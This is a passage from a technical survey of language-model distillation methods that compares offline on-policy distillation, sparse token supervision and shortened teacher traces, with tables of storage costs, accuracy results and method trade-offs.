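A teacher's traces do not depend on the student, so DeepSeek could train all six of its students on one set. With on-policy distillation, each student would need its own rollouts and teacher scores, and would need new ones as it learned.

Offline OPD is meant to avoid the repetition. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes a method in which the student writes its rollouts once, the teacher scores them once, and training reuses both. The disk space needed depends on what the developer stores. The table assumes two bytes per number, four bytes per token label and a teacher with a 4,096-number hidden state.

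| Stored for each position | One 32,768-token trace | 10,000 such traces |
|---|---|---|
| All of the teacher's logits | 10 GB | 100 TB |
| The teacher's final hidden state | 270 MB | 2.7 TB |
| The teacher's 256 most probable tokens | 50 MB | 500 GB |
| The teacher's 32 most probable tokens | 6 MB | 63 GB |
| The teacher's probability for the student's token | 66 KB | 0.7 GB |

However, stored rollouts become outdated as the student changes. A developer could store new rollouts periodically, with resource use between that of the two methods. The *Trajectory Learnability* paper also warns that errors in the teacher's feedback matter more when the student trains on them repeatedly. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* takes a stricter approach, copying the student's latest parameters to the rollout software before every round.

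### Training on fewer tokens

Sparse supervision, which trains on as few as one or two tokens per rollout, looks like a way to reduce memory use and computing time. The table shows how the choice of tokens affected one of Liu, Xu and colleagues' student models, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and an HMMT set.

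| Tokens that the student trains on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 8.7 |
| All | 27.5 |
| One at random per rollout | 15.6 |
| The one with the most negative score | 26.8 |
| The one with the most positive score | 29.0 |
| Both extremes | 28.9 |
| The most extreme 0.05% at each end | 30.1 |

The differences among the last four rows are too small to rank them, but all four are close to full supervision. As the group removed tokens, accuracy in several of their experiments dropped at first and then recovered when very few tokens remained. They hypothesize that much of the feedback late in a rollout concerns prefixes that follow an early mistake, and that the student may never write those prefixes again after an update.

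None of this saves much time at present, because the student still has to generate every rollout in full and the teacher has to score all of it before the software can find the extreme tokens. The saving is in the output layer, where the update needs logits at only one or two positions. Methods that stop rollouts early save much more because they generate less text.

### Shorter traces from the teacher

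SFT also takes less computation when the training solutions are shorter. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two large teachers write about 283,000 correct solutions each, then had other models rewrite the reasoning in a much shorter form. Training on the short versions used 12% to 30% as many tokens as training on the originals and ran 2.0 to 7.6 times as fast. The students' answers were 3 to 19 times shorter.

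The original traces gave the highest accuracy for every student and both teachers. The table shows results for four students after full fine-tuning on solutions from the larger teacher, Qwen3.5-397B.

| Student | Original traces | Shortened by a 70-billion model | Shortened by a 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
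| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |

Griot and colleagues also truncated the original traces to the length of the shortest versions. For the two smaller students, this usually worked worse than rewriting, so the content of a short trace matters as well as its length. Under the linear bound from the theory section, a shorter trace leaves fewer chances to go off course, yet these students lost accuracy, perhaps because the rewriting removed intermediate steps they needed. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions and short word problems, so they are a poor guide to competition mathematics.

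Memory limits can force a developer to shorten traces in any case. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) trained students of 3 to 4 billion parameters on a single 80 GB GPU, using solutions obtained from DeepSeek-V4 through its online service. They kept only the first 8,192 characters of each trace. Their students did slightly better with short traces than with long ones on a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. SFT on stored text is the only approach discussed here that fits such a small budget with so strong a teacher.

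### Choosing a method

The choice of method usually depends first on access to the teacher. If the teacher returns only text, the developer can use SFT or a mixed method such as Yan and colleagues', in which the teacher finishes the student's answers. Stored teacher traces are most useful to a developer who plans to train several students. OPD suits a single student with a teacher from the same model family, especially if SFT has already brought the student close to the teacher. The table's length limits for OPD come from Li, Zuo and colleagues' test with one small student, and they depend more on the quality of the teacher's feedback than on the hardware.

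| Method | Memory | Time | Access to the teacher | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher traces | Student only during training | The teacher writes each trace once; every student can reuse it | Text only | 32,768 tokens in Wang and colleagues' training |
| Mixed methods (SKD, MOTAB) | Both models while writing the data, then the student only | 24 to 32 GPU-hours per 1,000 traces, then SFT | Probabilities for the student's text; text alone for Yan and colleagues' version | Up to 32,768 tokens for MOTAB |
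| Sampled-token OPD | Both models, in turns or on separate machines; one teacher number per token | New rollouts throughout training, plus one teacher pass for each | Probability of each token the student wrote; matching tokenizer | Best at 3,000 to 7,000 tokens; no gain or a decline from 10,000 |
| Full-vocabulary OPD | As above, plus about 30 GB per 32,768-token trace, or under 2 GB when computed in pieces | As above, plus recomputing the output layer | All logits, or the teacher's parameters; matching tokenizer | Probably similar, since the teacher reads the same prefixes |
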